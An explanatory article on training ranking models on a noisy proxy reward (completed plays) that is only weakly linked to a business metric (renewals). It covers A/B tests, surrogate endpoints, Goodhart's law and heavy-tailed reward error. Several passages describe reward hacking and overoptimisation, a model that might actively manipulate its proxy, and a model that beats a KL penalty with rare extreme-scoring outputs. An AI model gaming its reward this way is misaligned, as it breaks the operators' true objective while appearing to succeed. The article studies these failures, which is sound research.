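# Training on a noisy proxy reward that is only weakly linked to the business metric

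## What a proxy reward is and how training on one can fail

A proxy reward is a measurable signal that a company trains a machine-learning model to increase in place of the outcome the company wants. The signal is usually something users do within minutes or days, such as clicking, finishing a video or pressing a thumbs-up button. The outcome is usually a business metric such as renewals, revenue or profit, which industry papers call the north star. Recommender systems, which pick what to show on a home page or in a feed, mostly work this way. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) write in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* that companies "almost invariably" train these systems on short-term metrics, even though the same people come back for months or years.

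Training on a proxy reward instead of the business metric often works. When it fails, the proxy reward rises while the business metric stays flat, changes too little to notice, or falls.

An imaginary video subscription service charges its members monthly, and 90% of them renew each month. A ranking model decides which titles appear on each member's home screen and in what order. The company wants more renewals, but it trains the model on completed plays. Each recommendation earns a reward of 1 if the member watches the title to the end and 0 otherwise.

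### The training loop and the A/B test

The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards that follow its own actions. When a member opens the app, the model uses what the service knows about that member (viewing history, device, time of day) to produce a ranking, which is its action. The service then logs a reward based on whether the member finishes something. A training program adjusts the model's parameters so that, in similar circumstances, rankings that led to completed plays become more likely and the others less likely. The new version goes live and the process repeats.

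This training loop does not use renewals. One change to the model might raise completed plays by recommending better films, and another by filling the screen with twenty-minute episodes that are easy to finish. If both changes earn the same reward, training reinforces them equally.

Netflix uses a more elaborate version. *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang et al., 2024) describes a contextual bandit, a simpler form of reinforcement learning that credits each action with its own reward and ignores its effect on later visits. The paper's example proxy reward combines whether the member played the title, finished it and gave it a thumbs-up. Some members take weeks to finish a show, so a separate model predicts the feedback that has not arrived yet, and the bandit trains on those predictions without waiting for the real feedback.

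To learn whether a new model is better for the business, a company runs an A/B test. It assigns members at random to the old model or the new one and compares their outcomes. If 90.2% of the members on the new model renew and 90.0% of those on the old one do, the estimated treatment effect is 0.2 percentage points. Because assignment is random, a price rise or a holiday affects both groups alike and won't be mistaken for an effect of the model, though it can make the comparison noisier. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) describes tests of two to six months that measure whether members used the changed part of the product more, whether they streamed more overall, and whether more of them kept their subscriptions. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt had no reliable way to measure word of mouth, which reaches people outside the experiment.

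*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. The participants put the typical length of a test at three days to three months, and agreed that the outcomes platforms care most about appear too late for ordinary tests to measure.

### Why teams do not train on renewals

The obvious remedy is to make renewal the reward. Pan and colleagues call training on retention alone impractical, and the running example shows why.

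Renewals come long after many of the recommendations that influence them. A bad recommendation on the second of the month may not affect a renewal until the thirtieth, and by then the model has made many more recommendations. *Progressive Horizon Learning*, by Yi, Zumwalt and colleagues at Amazon, reports that the long-term metrics of subscription and shopping services can take several months to mature. Renewals are also sparse. Each member makes one renewal decision a month, after what may be hundreds of recommendations, and nine times in ten the member renews regardless of what the model did.

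The business metric is also noisy. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt write that much of the monthly cancellation at Netflix came from failed payments rather than a decision to leave. Better film rankings can't prevent those cancellations. Maystre and colleagues, who work on podcast recommendations at Spotify, say that big A/B tests often can't distinguish the effects of even large, lasting changes to recommendations from ordinary variation in behaviour. The effect of a single recommendation is far smaller, and they compare estimating it to estimating how one unhealthy meal affects a person's lifetime health.

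The last obstacle is deciding how to divide credit among the steps that lead to a reward. Suppose a member finds a series through search, sees it again on the home screen a week later, watches it to the end and renews. Any of those steps might deserve the credit, and the value of the search result may depend on the later home screen appearance. Different teams often run search and the home screen, which makes it harder to divide the credit sensibly.

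A system can still be trained on a long-term outcome. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a ranking system at the Chinese video app Kuaishou to shorten the time until a user's next visit. They divided each return time by a predicted one to reduce the noise, and trained separate models for very active and less active users. In a live test against an established method of tuning the same ranking, app openings were 0.45% higher after about 100 days and next-day retention was 0.053% higher, a large gain for such platforms. Kuaishou's problem was easier than that of a service with monthly renewals, because users usually return to the app within hours or days. The team also kept watch time and interactions as supplementary rewards, because learning from return visits alone was inefficient.

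At Spotify, Maystre and colleagues instead predicted whether a listener would form a lasting habit with the particular podcast being recommended, without considering total use of the app. In one A/B test, listening that came from recommendations rose by 81% over 60 days among the affected users. Habit with one show is still a proxy for what Spotify wants, but a much closer one than a first click.

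### From the model to the renewal

In the running example, the company is relying on a causal chain:

ranking model → titles shown → completed plays → satisfaction with the service → renewal

External factors, meaning anything outside the model's control that moves the metric, enter at the last step. Examples include a rival's hit release, a price increase, and the arrival of summer. Completed plays come earlier in the chain than most of these factors, which makes plays a convenient training signal but also means they carry little information about whether the later links hold.

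Those links can fail in several ways. Extra completed plays may not increase satisfaction, or they may increase it only up to a point. Schultzberg, a data scientist at Spotify, raises the second possibility for liked songs in *When Proxy Metrics Break*, since a listener with hundreds of likes may gain nothing from more. The model may also affect renewals in ways that don't depend on the proxy. For example, a home screen full of short, easy episodes could make members think the catalogue is thin, even though they finish more episodes.

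Companies often justify a proxy with a correlation, but it is easy to pick the wrong one. Suppose half of a service's members have free evenings, finish ten titles a month, and renew at 95%. The other half are busy, finish two titles, and renew at 85%. Across members, eight more completed plays go with a renewal rate ten percentage points higher. The service then launches a model that favours short episodes. Everyone finishes two more titles a month, which raises the average from six to eight, but nobody likes the service any better. Someone relying on the correlation across members would expect 92.5% to renew, but the rate stays at 90%.

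The pattern across members is the user-level correlation, which is how far users who score high on the proxy also score high on the business metric. Training relies on the effect-level correlation, which is how far *changes* that raise the proxy also raise the metric. In the example, free time alone produces the user-level correlation and adds nothing to the effect-level one. The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop also pointed to free time, noting that people with more of it both engage more and stay longer.

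The correlation between a proxy and the business metric across people can have the opposite sign to the correlation between treatment effects on the two. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example: people who click more may also buy more, yet making titles more clickbaity can reduce purchases. By contrast, *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) plots the measured effects of 50 variants from 15 A/B tests at Netflix, and the variants that raised clicks tended strongly to raise plays as well. Plays were the goal of that programme, though, so the plot leaves out the later step from plays to renewal.

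A strong effect-level correlation may also break down once a team starts optimising for the proxy. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about British monetary policy. *Over Optimization*, by Lambert, quotes his original warning that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". One participant in the workshop gave an example. Past experiments might show that engagement on day 7 goes with engagement on day 60, so a team starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. Day-7 engagement rises, but the reason it used to predict day-60 engagement is gone. When a trained model raises its reward through behaviour that does not serve the true objective (here renewals, which may themselves stand in for what is good for members), researchers call it reward hacking, whether or not anyone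 intended it.

### What "the metric did not improve" can mean

After a launch, a team may report that the new model "did not improve renewals", which can mean at least four different things. The figures below are from the same imaginary example.

| What happened | Completed plays among live members | True renewal rate | What an ordinary A/B test shows for renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy did not move | No change | 90.00% | No significant change |
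| The proxy moved and the metric did not | Up 10% | 90.00% | No significant change |
| The metric rose by too little to detect | Up 10% | 90.05% | No significant change |
| The metric fell | Up 10% | 89.70% | A fall, if the test is large enough |

The top row can occur even though the model was trained to raise completed plays, because engineers first score a new model offline, on records of past behaviour that cover only what earlier models showed. An offline gain may not carry over to live members. Pan and colleagues say that better offline scores at Netflix often led to flat or even negative results in A/B tests. They usually attribute this to a proxy that is poorly aligned with long-term satisfaction, which would belong in one of the other rows. Counting completed plays in the A/B test distinguishes the top row from the others.

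Gomez-Uribe and Hunt explain that a proxy can move while the business metric doesn't, because members watch more from the changed row of the screen and correspondingly less from the others. They saw these local gains more often than gains in overall viewing, and gains in overall viewing more often than gains in retention. Schultzberg recalls teams working on a proxy that rose by 20% while the long-term metric "barely moved". He gives no further figures, so it's hard to say whether the true effect on that metric was zero or just small.

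That difference can be worth money. With ten million members, a rise in the renewal rate from 90.00% to 90.05% means 5,000 more renewals a month, but chance commonly produces a gap of that size between two groups of half a million. Chou writes that the vast majority of changes to a digital subscription product have effects on retention that only very large experiments can detect. A company that treats "no significant change" as "no effect" will therefore reject some models that improve retention.

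The worst case is a real fall in the business metric. Statisticians call its most troubling form, in which every sign from the proxy was encouraging, the surrogate paradox. It seems to be uncommon. Most of the workshop's participants did not consider reversals between short-run and long-run effects a prevalent concern, and they thought published work overstates them because reversals make better stories. They also conceded that systematic public evidence is scarce. The exceptions they listed included changes to signals of content quality, which are uncomfortably close to what a ranking model does when it learns to favour whatever people finish.

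A fifth pattern appears only over time, when the metric rises and then falls. Sigerson and colleagues recount that Facebook once removed some quality safeguards, including the one against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month, the group was more active than other users by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years it was less active. A one-month test would have looked like a success. Something similar can happen during training, when early gains on the proxy help the true objective and later ones damage it. Lambert distinguishes this problem, called overoptimisation, from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An overoptimised model does score better on the proxy, even with new users, but the proxy is a flawed measure of the true objective.

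There are several kinds of evidence on how often each of these happens, but none covers the whole chain. Mathematical theory can show when raising a proxy must help and when it may hurt, but not how common those conditions are. In training experiments with a known objective, researchers can track the proxy and the true objective side by side, but the setting is artificial. Archives of past A/B tests provide effect-level correlations for the kinds of change companies have already tried, which may differ from what a model finds under heavy training. Randomised tests of deployed systems measure effects on real users, usually for a limited time. Companies' own accounts, which matter most for language models trained on users' reactions, can document a failure and how the company noticed it, but they rarely isolate the cause. Field trials of decision systems, where an organisation acts on a prediction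 such as who is likely to cancel, can test whether acting on the proxy changes the outcome the organisation wanted.

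## What theory says about a proxy with a weak causal link

Suppose the imaginary video service builds 100 versions of its ranking model, measures how much each one raises completed plays, and launches the version with the largest rise. The service ultimately wants renewals, and how much the launch raises the renewal rate depends mostly on the effect-level correlation between plays and renewals.

### The gain from launching the best of many changes

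Every version has a true treatment effect on plays and another on renewals. Suppose that across versions the two effects average zero and follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions) with correlation ρ. If a version's effect on plays is z standard deviations above average, its expected effect on renewals is then ρ × z standard deviations above average, with each effect measured in its own standard deviations. For example, if ρ is 0.5, a version that is two standard deviations up on plays is, on average, one standard deviation up on renewals.

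The service launches the version with the largest z. The largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Multiplying by the standard deviation of the effects on renewals turns the result back into percentage points:

expected gain = effect-level correlation × standard deviation of effects on the metric × expected maximum of n standard normal draws

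Most changes to an established product barely move renewals, so take that standard deviation to be 0.1 percentage points. For 100 versions the formula gives these results:

| Effect-level correlation | Expected gain in the renewal rate | Chance that the winner lowers renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 points | Under 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.13 points | 8% |
| 0.1 | 0.025 points | 40% |
| 0 | None | 50% |
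| −0.1 | A loss of 0.025 points | 60% |

The winner raises completed plays by the same amount in every row, so the launch looks equally impressive to the team whether renewals rise by a fifth of a percentage point or not at all. At a correlation of 0.1, the expected gain is 2,500 extra renewals a month among ten million members. Chance could easily hide a rise twice that size in a test with half a million members per group.

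The 40% comes from the part of each version's effect on renewals that is unrelated to plays. That part has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √(1 − 0.1²), or just under 0.1 points. The winner's expected gain of 0.025 points is therefore a quarter of a standard deviation above zero, and a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation has 40% of its mass below zero.

Testing more versions helps far less than improving the proxy. At a correlation of 0.1, going from 100 to 1,000 versions raises the expected gain from 0.025 to 0.032 points. A correlation of 0.8 gives an expected gain of 0.2 points with 100 versions. To match that at a correlation of 0.1, the best version's expected proxy score would have to be 20 standard deviations above the mean, which would take more versions than there are atoms in the observable universe.

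Reinforcement learning takes many small steps in whatever direction raises the reward, rather than choosing from a list, but the same correlation applies to these steps. Let θ be the angle between the change in the model's parameters that raises plays fastest and the one that raises renewals fastest. A small step in the plays direction raises renewals by cos θ times as much as an equally long step in the renewals direction. For small random changes, equally likely in every direction, cos θ is also the effect-level correlation. This holds only while effects stay proportional to step size, which is a reasonable assumption early in training but not later.

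Chou reaches a similar result for another common rule, launching every change whose effect on the proxy is significantly positive. Its expected return is proportional to the covariance between the true effects on the proxy and on the north star.

These results rest on strong assumptions. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, assume that the effects in past and future tests are drawn independently from one common distribution. They found no significant evidence against this in their company's tests, but warn that it fits fast-changing settings poorly. Chou also assumes that effects are normally distributed with a mean of zero, and reports that the main conclusions held in simulations with more extreme effects. Neither assumption guarantees that a correlation from past changes will apply to the changes produced by training a model,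 and the formula needs the correlation as an input.

### What noise in the proxy costs

The calculation so far uses each version's true effect on plays, but a real team has only estimates, which include sampling error. The proxy's reliability is the share of the variation in these estimates that comes from real differences between versions.

Sampling error increases the variance of the estimated effects on plays but does not change their covariance with the true effects on renewals. The correlation between the estimated effects on plays and the true effects on renewals is therefore the effect-level correlation multiplied by the square root of the reliability, and the expected gain shrinks by the same factor. With an effect-level correlation of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.25, the expected gain from the best of 100 versions falls from 0.2 points to 0.1.

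Tripuraneni and colleagues, who derive this rule, point out that the best proxy depends on the size of the test. Suppose a satisfaction survey has an effect-level correlation of 0.8 with renewals, but so few members answer it that its reliability is only 0.1. Clicks have a correlation of 0.4 and a reliability of 0.9. After adjusting for noise, the survey's correlation is 0.25 and that of clicks is 0.38, so clicks are the better proxy. In a test ten times larger, the survey's reliability rises to 0.53 and its adjusted correlation to 0.58, while that of clicks rises only to 0.40, so the survey becomes the better proxy.

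For effects that average zero, the estimated effect on the proxy and the true effect on the metric have the same sign with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation after adjusting for noise. The signs agree in 80% of tests when r is 0.8, but in only 53% when r is 0.1, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

Noise of this kind shrinks the expected gain towards zero but cannot make it negative. A proxy can do harm on average only if something is wrong with its causal link to the business metric.

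### Free time as a common cause

Free time already served to show why a correlation across members can mislead. Writing the example as two equations shows what training does to it. Put everything in standard deviations, and let the other influences be independent of free time and of each other:

plays = 0.71 × free time + other influences on plays

inclination to renew = 0.71 × free time + other influences on renewal

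Plays and the inclination to renew correlate at 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.5, across members. A line fitted to the data would predict that one more standard deviation of plays brings half a standard deviation more inclination to renew. Suppose the service now switches on a feature that starts a new short episode whenever the last one ends, which raises everyone's plays by one standard deviation. This changes only the equation for plays. Plays do not appear in the equation for the inclination to renew, so nobody becomes more likely to renew. The effect-level correlation is zero, and searching for versions with more plays will produce no expected gain in renewals.

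The correlation of 0.5 is real, and the service could predict quite well which members will renew by sorting them by plays. The mistake is to conclude that getting members to play more would make them more loyal. Comparing members with the same amount of free time would reveal this mistake, since plays and renewals are unrelated within such a group, but the service has no record of anyone's free time.

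*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a similar, hypothetical example for language models, in which longer answers tend to be better because informative answers are both long and good. A reward model, a program trained to predict how people will rate an answer, may then learn to give longer answers higher scores. Selecting for high scores would then produce longer answers that are no better.

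### The surrogate paradox

Medical researchers face the same problem when they use a surrogate, a short-term measure that predicts a treatment's effect on a later outcome, because measuring survival takes years. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) defined the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate improves the true outcome, yet the treatment makes the true outcome worse. The paper showed that this can happen even with surrogates that met the formal definitions of validity in use at the time. The sign of each link therefore doesn't determine the sign of the overall effect.

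The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele distinguished three routes to the paradox in 2013, and all of them can occur at the video service.

One is confounding, in which a common cause makes the surrogate look better than it is. Members in the earlier free-time example who finished eight more titles renewed at a rate ten points higher, or 1.25 points per title. Suppose each extra title actually lowers the renewal rate by 0.05 points, because members run out of things to watch sooner. Based on the correlation, a model that gets each member to finish two more titles should raise the renewal rate by 2.5 points, but it would lower it by 0.1 points.

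Another is a direct effect that bypasses the surrogate. Here each extra play raises the business metric by 0.1 points, so two more plays raise it by 0.2. But the model gets those plays by filling the home screen with short episodes, which makes the catalogue look thin and lowers the metric by 0.5 points. The net effect is a fall of 0.3 points, and the data on plays doesn't show it.

In the remaining route, the model's effect on plays and the effect of plays on renewals fall on different people. Suppose 80% of members are casual viewers who keep the service on in the background. The new model gets them to finish two more titles a month, which does nothing for their renewals. The other 20% are selective viewers. For them each finished title raises the renewal rate by one point, but the new model buries the films they like, and they finish one title fewer. The averages look fine:

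- The model raises completed plays by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4 per member.
- An extra completed play raises the renewal rate by 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 points on average.
- Multiplying the two predicts a gain of 0.28 points.

The true effect is a loss of 0.2 points, because renewals depend on plays only among the members who lost a play. Ju and Geng (2010), in *Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions*, attribute such reversals to unobserved confounders. In this example the confounder is viewer type, which determines both how a member responds to the model and how much a play affects renewal.

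This last route requires that the model lower plays for some members, or that watching more make some members less likely to renew. Otherwise, renewals could fall only through a direct effect. Breaking results down by group is therefore useful. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) gives the example of watch time, which might predict retention among new users but fatigue among heavy ones. In 30 simulated tests on data from a short-video platform, the early signals often moved the wrong way within particular groups of users, yet the best signal gave the right overall direction in 97% of tests. However, the tests compared personalised recommendations with random ones, which is a much bigger difference than any ordinary launch makes.

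The best-known real case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent irregular beats were more likely to die, and they had drugs that suppressed those beats. CAST took patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. Journal Watch (1991) summarised the final results for two of the drugs, flecainide and encainide. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The investigators had already stopped this part of the trial because of the deaths.

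*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* cites the antiarrhythmic drugs tested in CAST as a notable example of the paradox, and notes that they were approved because they suppressed irregular beats. Most cardiologists blame the deaths on the drugs themselves, which could trigger a fatal rhythm in a damaged heart. CAST shows that a treatment can kill people even when its mechanism is plausible and the surrogate responds as doctors hoped. Because it is a single famous case, it can't be used to estimate how often surrogates fail this way, in medicine or elsewhere.

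### When a surrogate can stand in for the outcome

The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal condition for a valid surrogate in 1989. The Prentice criterion requires the outcome Y to be independent of the treatment W given the surrogate S, so once the surrogate is known, knowing which treatment someone received doesn't help predict the outcome. For the video service, this means that members who finished eight titles under the new model must renew at the same rate as members who finished eight under the old one. That may well be false if the titles finished under the new model are mostly twenty-minute episodes.

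*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) uses this criterion as the basis for a method that technology companies have since adopted. The method combines two datasets. One is an experiment that records the treatment and several short-term measures but ends before the outcome can be observed. The other is historical data that include the same short-term measures and the outcome, but not the treatment. The analyst uses the historical data to predict the outcome from the short-term measures, applies that prediction to everyone in the experiment, and compares the average prediction in the treatment and control groups.

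The method needs three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** assignment to the old or new version has no hidden connection with the outcome. Randomisation takes care of this.
- **Surrogacy:** the Prentice criterion holds, so the treatment affects the outcome only through the short-term measures, and no hidden factor influences both those measures and the outcome.
- **Comparability:** the short-term measures predict the outcome in the same way in both datasets, and the historical data cover every combination of values that occurs in the experiment.

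Short-term proxies can work well. Athey and colleagues tested one on a job training programme in California by setting aside the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and predicting them with data from three other sites. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to recover the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the actual nine-year outcomes.

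A prediction can be more precise than the outcome it predicts. If surrogacy holds, whatever happens to people's employment after the sixth quarter, beyond what the first six predict, is unrelated to the programme and only adds noise, which the prediction leaves out. Begg and Leung object to this approach in *On the use of surrogate end points in randomized trials*. They discuss a proposal for breast cancer trials in which predictors of death would supply nearly three times as much information about a treatment's effect on deaths as the deaths themselves. They accept the calculation but call the strategy flawed, and they say the fundamental problem is the Prentice criterion itself. The extra information comes from assuming that surrogacy holds, so the estimate will be precise whether or not the assumption is true.

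If the company trains its model on the surrogate, unconfoundedness still holds because an A/B test of the trained model is still randomised. But training may violate the other two assumptions.

Surrogacy is at risk because the reward gives equal credit to every way of raising completed plays, including those with side effects on renewals that plays do not capture. If a harmful way of raising plays is easier than recommending better films, training will favour it. Comparability is at risk because the historical data come from earlier models. A new model can change what a completed play is worth, or push members to numbers of plays that hardly anyone reached before.

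Athey and colleagues give an example in which comparability fails. In historical data on informative advertisements, people who click are more likely to buy. A clickbait advertisement then attracts many clicks from people with no interest in the product, so an analyst who relies on clicks will predict too many sales. Adding time spent on the seller's website as a second surrogate reduces the error. This helps in evaluating an advertisement but offers less protection when a model trains on the combined measure, since the model can learn to raise time on the website too.

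A company cannot detect these failures from the two datasets alone, because neither contains both the treatment and the outcome. It needs some experiments that last long enough to record renewals. Athey and colleagues recommend building a library of surrogates that have matched long-term results across several studies. For a trained model, the most relevant entries would be tests of other models trained on the same surrogate.

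### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways optimising a proxy can break its link to a goal into four groups. Most of the failures described so far fit one of them, and the groups need different remedies.

The selection formula describes regressional Goodhart. A version with an exceptional proxy score probably has both a good effect on the goal and a lucky error, so the goal improves by less than the score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Garrabrant, compares this to choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect occurs with every imperfect measure. It is the mildest of the four because the goal still improves and a team can correct its expectations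 by discounting the score.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Sometimes the relationship was always curved, but the data covered too little of it to show the curve. A straight line may fit members who finish between two and ten titles a month and be badly wrong for those who finish thirty. In other cases the relationship itself changes, as when wind exceeds the speed an instrument was built to measure. Comparability fails in this way when a trained model takes members outside the range of the historical data. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the company has no observations from the new range.

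Causal Goodhart occurs when the company's own intervention changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. The autoplay feature in the free-time example is one such case. Manheim and Garrabrant call that case metric manipulation, and illustrate it with a teacher who changes pupils' grades without improving what they have learned. Their scheme has no separate category for side effects that bypass the proxy, or for effects that fall on different people. Both are closest to causal Goodhart, because they arise only when the company changes something. More data of the same kind will not fix a causal problem, but an experiment that measures the goal can reveal it.

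Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. If the video service paid studios for each completed play, a studio could earn more by cutting a film into ten short parts. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras, so people began breeding cobras. A ranking model that simply follows its reward is not an adversary in this sense. Gao, Schulman and Hilton extend the term to a model that actively manipulates its proxy. They thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to do this, but that later models might be able to, and that their results might then no longer apply.

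### When extreme errors dominate

In the selection formula, a positive correlation means that more selection always brings more gain. This assumes a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows what can happen when that assumption fails.

We can write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Power laws, which describe city sizes and financial returns, are heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

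A very high score can come from a large V, a large error X, or both. If V and X are both normal, an extreme value of either is so improbable that a very high score usually comes from both being fairly large, so selecting for higher scores keeps selecting for higher V. If X is heavy-tailed and V is not, a very high score is by far most likely to come from one enormous error, and V is probably ordinary.

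For example, suppose V is standard normal and X is independent of V with a variance of 3. In one case, X is normal. In the other, X follows a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but produces extreme values far more often.

| Score on the proxy | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
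| 5 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

Both proxies have a correlation of exactly 0.5 with the true value, so a company that knew only the correlation could not tell them apart. With moderate selection, the heavy-tailed proxy is better. But beyond a score of about 3, it becomes a steadily worse guide, and a change that scores 20 is barely better than one picked at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find the same pattern in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores.

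Kwa and colleagues prove the general result for a company that accepts only options scoring above some threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the accepted options falls back to the average of all options if the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. The average true value instead grows without bound if the tail of the error shrinks faster than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit. Both theorems require the error to be independent of the true value.

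Developers of language models usually try to limit such problems with a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's outputs have drifted from those of the original model. Kwa and colleagues show that heavy-tailed error can make this penalty ineffective. A model can behave normally nearly all the time and very occasionally produce an output with an enormous score. If it produces outputs scoring above t with probability c/t, those outputs add roughly c to the average reward however large t is, while the penalty shrinks towards zero as t grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that such a model exists, but they think training in the usual set-up probably would not find it.

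Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails by scoring tens of thousands of texts with two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized. The scores were mostly close to normal, and none gave clear evidence of a heavy tail. Other proxies may differ. The completed-play reward is either 0 or 1, so no single play can produce an enormous error, but revenue and total watch time have no fixed maximum. Capping the reward removes the extreme scores but risks ignoring extreme results that are real. They give the example of a trading program that would no longer have reason to avoid a huge loss.

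Independence is the most doubtful assumption. If the error is independent of the true value, selecting options with proxy scores above a threshold does at least as well on average as picking at random, because options with higher true values are at least as likely to pass. Selection can therefore do worse than random only if the error and the true value are related. Kwa and colleagues believe that they usually are, partly because Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that heavy optimisation reduced the true objective, which would not happen with light-tailed, independent errors.

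They also show that the gain can vanish even with light-tailed errors if the errors are not independent of true value. In their counterexample, the proxy has large, normally distributed errors for options of middling value and no error for very good or very bad ones. The errors average zero at every level of value, but the highest scores all go to middling options with large positive errors, so the gain again falls to zero under strong selection. A video service would have much the same problem if misleading thumbnails could help only its mediocre titles.

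## How noise and external factors hide or distort the effect of training

Whatever reward the video service trains on, both the model and external factors influence it. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, split the reward into two parts that add up to the whole:

reward = external part + controllable part

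The external part depends only on circumstances that the model's actions don't affect. The controllable part depends on the model's actions and may also depend on circumstances. For example, a good home screen could matter more in the week of a rival's big release. Dietterich and colleagues prove that any policy (the model's rule for choosing actions) that is best for the controllable part is also best for the whole reward, because the external part adds the same amount to the value of every available action.

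In one mobile phone network, a program sets the signal strength at which phones may switch to another frequency band. Its reward is higher when fewer customers suffer from low bandwidth, but the number who do depends heavily on how many customers are using the network, which varies with news, special events and traffic accidents. If the program tries a good setting during a big concert, it will still get a poor reward.

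### Noise that slows learning without biasing it

Policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning methods, make it easy to see what the external part does to training. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the model picks home screen a for a member in circumstances s. After each reward R, the training program changes the model's parameters by a small multiple of

∇ log π(a|s) × R

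where ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction that makes the chosen home screen more likely. The average of these changes over many members is the gradient, the direction that raises the expected reward fastest.

Suppose part of R is an external amount u that is unrelated to the choice of home screen. In given circumstances, its average contribution is the average of u times the sum of π(a|s) × ∇ log π(a|s) over all home screens. Each term in that sum equals ∇π(a|s), the change in one probability. Probabilities always sum to 1, so their changes sum to zero, and the external part contributes nothing on average, however large it is. In a finite batch of data, its contributions don't cancel exactly, which adds noise.

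Suppose the service trains directly on renewals and picks between two home screens at random, each half the time. 90.2% of members renew after seeing screen A, and 90.0% after seeing screen B. The model has a single parameter, the log-odds of showing A, so each renewal pushes the parameter up by 0.5 after A and down by 0.5 after B. The true gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.002, or 0.0005. A single member's contribution to the gradient estimate has a standard deviation of 0.47, almost a thousand times larger. The service needs about 900,000 members just to bring the sampling error down to the size of the gradient.

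The service can easily remove most of that noise by subtracting a baseline of 0.901, the average renewal rate, from every reward, so that a renewal counts as +0.099 and a cancellation as −0.901. Subtracting a constant adds no bias, for the same reason that u adds none. The number of members needed falls to about 89,000, because training no longer strongly reinforces a home screen just because it preceded a renewal that would have happened anyway.

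A baseline is usually the reward the training program expects in the current circumstances. In *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, Mao, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018) point out that this works badly when important external events come after the action. Their simplest example is a program that sends computing jobs to one of two servers. Sending each job to the shorter queue is best, but if a burst of large jobs follows a good choice, the queues build up and the choice looks bad. They prove that a baseline can use such later events without adding bias, as long as the actions did not influence them. With a baseline that took account of the jobs that arrived, the variance of the gradient estimates was 50 times lower than with the standard one, and the trained program earned 33% more reward in tests.

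The video service could do something similar by having its baseline for early March account for a hit that a rival released later that month. But it would have more trouble estimating the baseline than Mao and colleagues did. They trained repeatedly on the same sequence of events, which is simple in a simulator, but the service can't repeat the events of March.

Dietterich and colleagues instead estimate the external part of the reward with a regression and train on the remainder. They tested this in a simulator built from five days of hourly data on a network of 105 cells. The program trained on the remainder converged in 165 steps. An otherwise identical program trained on the full reward had made 73% of the same improvement by then and caught up after another 90 steps, so the noise slowed training but did not lead to a worse policy.

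Removing the external part can also backfire. If it tends to be high when the controllable part is low, the two partly cancel, and the controllable part alone may vary more than the total. Removal reduces the variance only if

variance of external part > −2 × covariance of the two parts

In an artificial problem that violated this condition, a program given the true controllable part of the reward learned more slowly than one that used the full reward.

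*Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) studies systems in which external variables account for most of the randomness. Algorithms that exploit this structure need much less data, but the reward they lose while learning still grows with the number of states the external variables can take. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this growth.

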